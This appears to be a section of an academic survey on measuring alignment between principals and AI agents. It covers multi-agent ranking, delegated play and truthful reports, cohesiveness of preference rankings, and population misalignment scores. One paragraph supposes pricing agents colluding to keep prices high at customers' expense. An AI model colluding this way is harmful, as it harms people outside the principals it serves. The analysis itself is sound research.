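### Limits of the model and later work

The model assumes exactly one agent per principal. *ALIGN* (2026) instead studies one principal who ranks answers from several language-model agents. It proves that using several agents can give better results than using one, because the principal has more chances of receiving a good answer. The proof assumes that the agents have the same information and similar abilities, and that their utilities are not negatively correlated with the principal's. Without the last assumption, additional agents might submit answers that work against the principal.

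Delegation can also pass through a chain of agents. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) traces each AI delegate back through the chain to the person whose welfare it ultimately serves. It treats the gap between the delegate's objective and that person's welfare as an agency cost, economists' term for what someone loses by acting through another party.

Sourbut and colleagues also assume that the principals do nothing themselves. In practice, principals at least decide what to tell their agents and may have reason to misstate their preferences. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) analyses games in which each principal gives a report to a proxy that then plays for them. A report can only lead the proxy to some of the possible actions, so delegation amounts to playing the original game with fewer strategies. A principal can therefore gain from a different report only through the actions that the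 proxy can be made to take, and an analysis that ignores this restriction would overstate the incentive to misreport. In 60,000 random games with private information, players' average regret was 1.64 when measured against all actions but 1.17 against those actions only. Regret was strictly lower on the second measure in 58 per cent of cases.

The bound covers only the welfare of the principals in the game. If several shops delegate their pricing to agents, the agents may cooperate by keeping prices high. Their collective capability is then high and the shops do well, but customers pay more. The ability that helps agents solve cooperation problems among their principals can therefore also help them collude against everyone else. The analysis would include the customers' loss only if it counted them as principals.

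### Cohesiveness of rankings

Collective alignment requires numerical utilities, but economists have also studied how to measure agreement in a group when each person only ranks a set of objects. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2012), in *Measuring the Cohesiveness of Preferences*, compare two ways of doing this. One averages the agreement between every two people. The other takes the margin by which the group prefers one object to another and averages it over all pairs of objects. If eight of ten people prefer x to y, the margin is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

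They prove that six conditions, such as treating all objects alike and giving the same value when every person in the group is duplicated, leave only a one-parameter family of measures. A pair of objects with margin m contributes m[t + (1 − t)m], where t can be anything from 0 to 2. The contribution is m when t = 1 and m² when t = 0. The second case corresponds to averaging over pairs of people, because two people drawn at random agree about the objects with probability (1 + m²)/2.

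Whether we average the margins or their squares affects comparisons between groups. Suppose one group agrees completely about one pair of objects and is evenly divided about another, while a second group is split 75 to 25 on both pairs. The average margin is 0.5 in each group, but the average squared margin is 0.5 in the first group and 0.25 in the second.

Neither method accounts for which objects people agree about. In *Do we agree?* (2010), Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz argue that agreement about the objects the group ranks highest should count more.

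| | First person | Second person | Third person | Unanimous about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | x, y, z | x, y, z | y, z, x | y over z |
| Second case | x, y, z | x, z, y | y, x, z | x over z |

In both cases, two people agree on five-ninths of the comparisons on average, and a majority ranks x above y and y above z. But the unanimous judgement involves the group's favourite, x, only in the second case. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz therefore consider the second case more cohesive, and derive a family of weighted averages that can reflect this. For example, with a weight of 3 on the comparison of x and y, 2 on x and z, and 1 on y and z, the cohesiveness is 0.44 in the first case and 0.56 in the second.

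This idea would also be useful for delegation, where agreement about the best available outcomes often matters more than agreement about poor ones. But rankings leave out how strong preferences are, so cohesiveness, unlike collective alignment, cannot bound a loss of welfare.

### Misalignment across a population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement in a population that can include both people and AI systems. It divides life into problem areas, such as shopping for food or driving, and assumes that each member has at most one goal in each area. Every pair of goals has a conflict value from 0 (compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). Misalignment in an area is the average conflict between two members chosen at random. Each pair's conflict can also be multiplied by √(w₁w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the importance that the two members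 attach to the area. The overall score is the average misalignment over all areas.

One example involves a shop, a customer and the shop's recommender system. For food, all three have compatible goals, with a conflict value of 0.1 for each pair, and the misalignment is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the shop wants to clear its stock and the recommender system maximises spending. The misalignment there is 0.42, and the average over both categories is 0.26.

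Reporting the areas separately is useful because the same recommender system can serve a customer well in one area and badly in another. But an average over the population does not show who is in conflict. For household goods, the weighted conflict is 0.70 between the customer and the recommender system but only 0.25 between the shop and the system, so the system is fairly well aligned if its principal is the shop, but not if its principal is the customer.

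The score also depends on how the analyst divides the areas. In another example, Kierans and colleagues consider a self-driving car that encounters a pedestrian, with eight kinds of traffic event as the areas. If the car and the pedestrian conflict completely in every area, their weighted conflict is 0.70 for collisions with pedestrians but only 0.21 on average, because the pedestrian cares little about events such as the car running a red light. Adding minor areas therefore makes a serious conflict look small. Kierans and colleagues also set the conflict values by hand, and their model leaves out differences in power and the possibility that two goals support each other.

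Population misalignment and cohesiveness can rank divided groups in opposite orders. In a large population, misalignment is about 0.5 for two equal factions with mutually exclusive goals and about 0.9 for ten such factions, because two random members are more likely to belong to different factions when there are ten. Cohesiveness, measured by the average margin, is 0 for two equal factions with opposite rankings, which is the lowest possible value. It averages about 0.25 for ten equal factions with unrelated rankings, because some of them agree on each comparison by chance.
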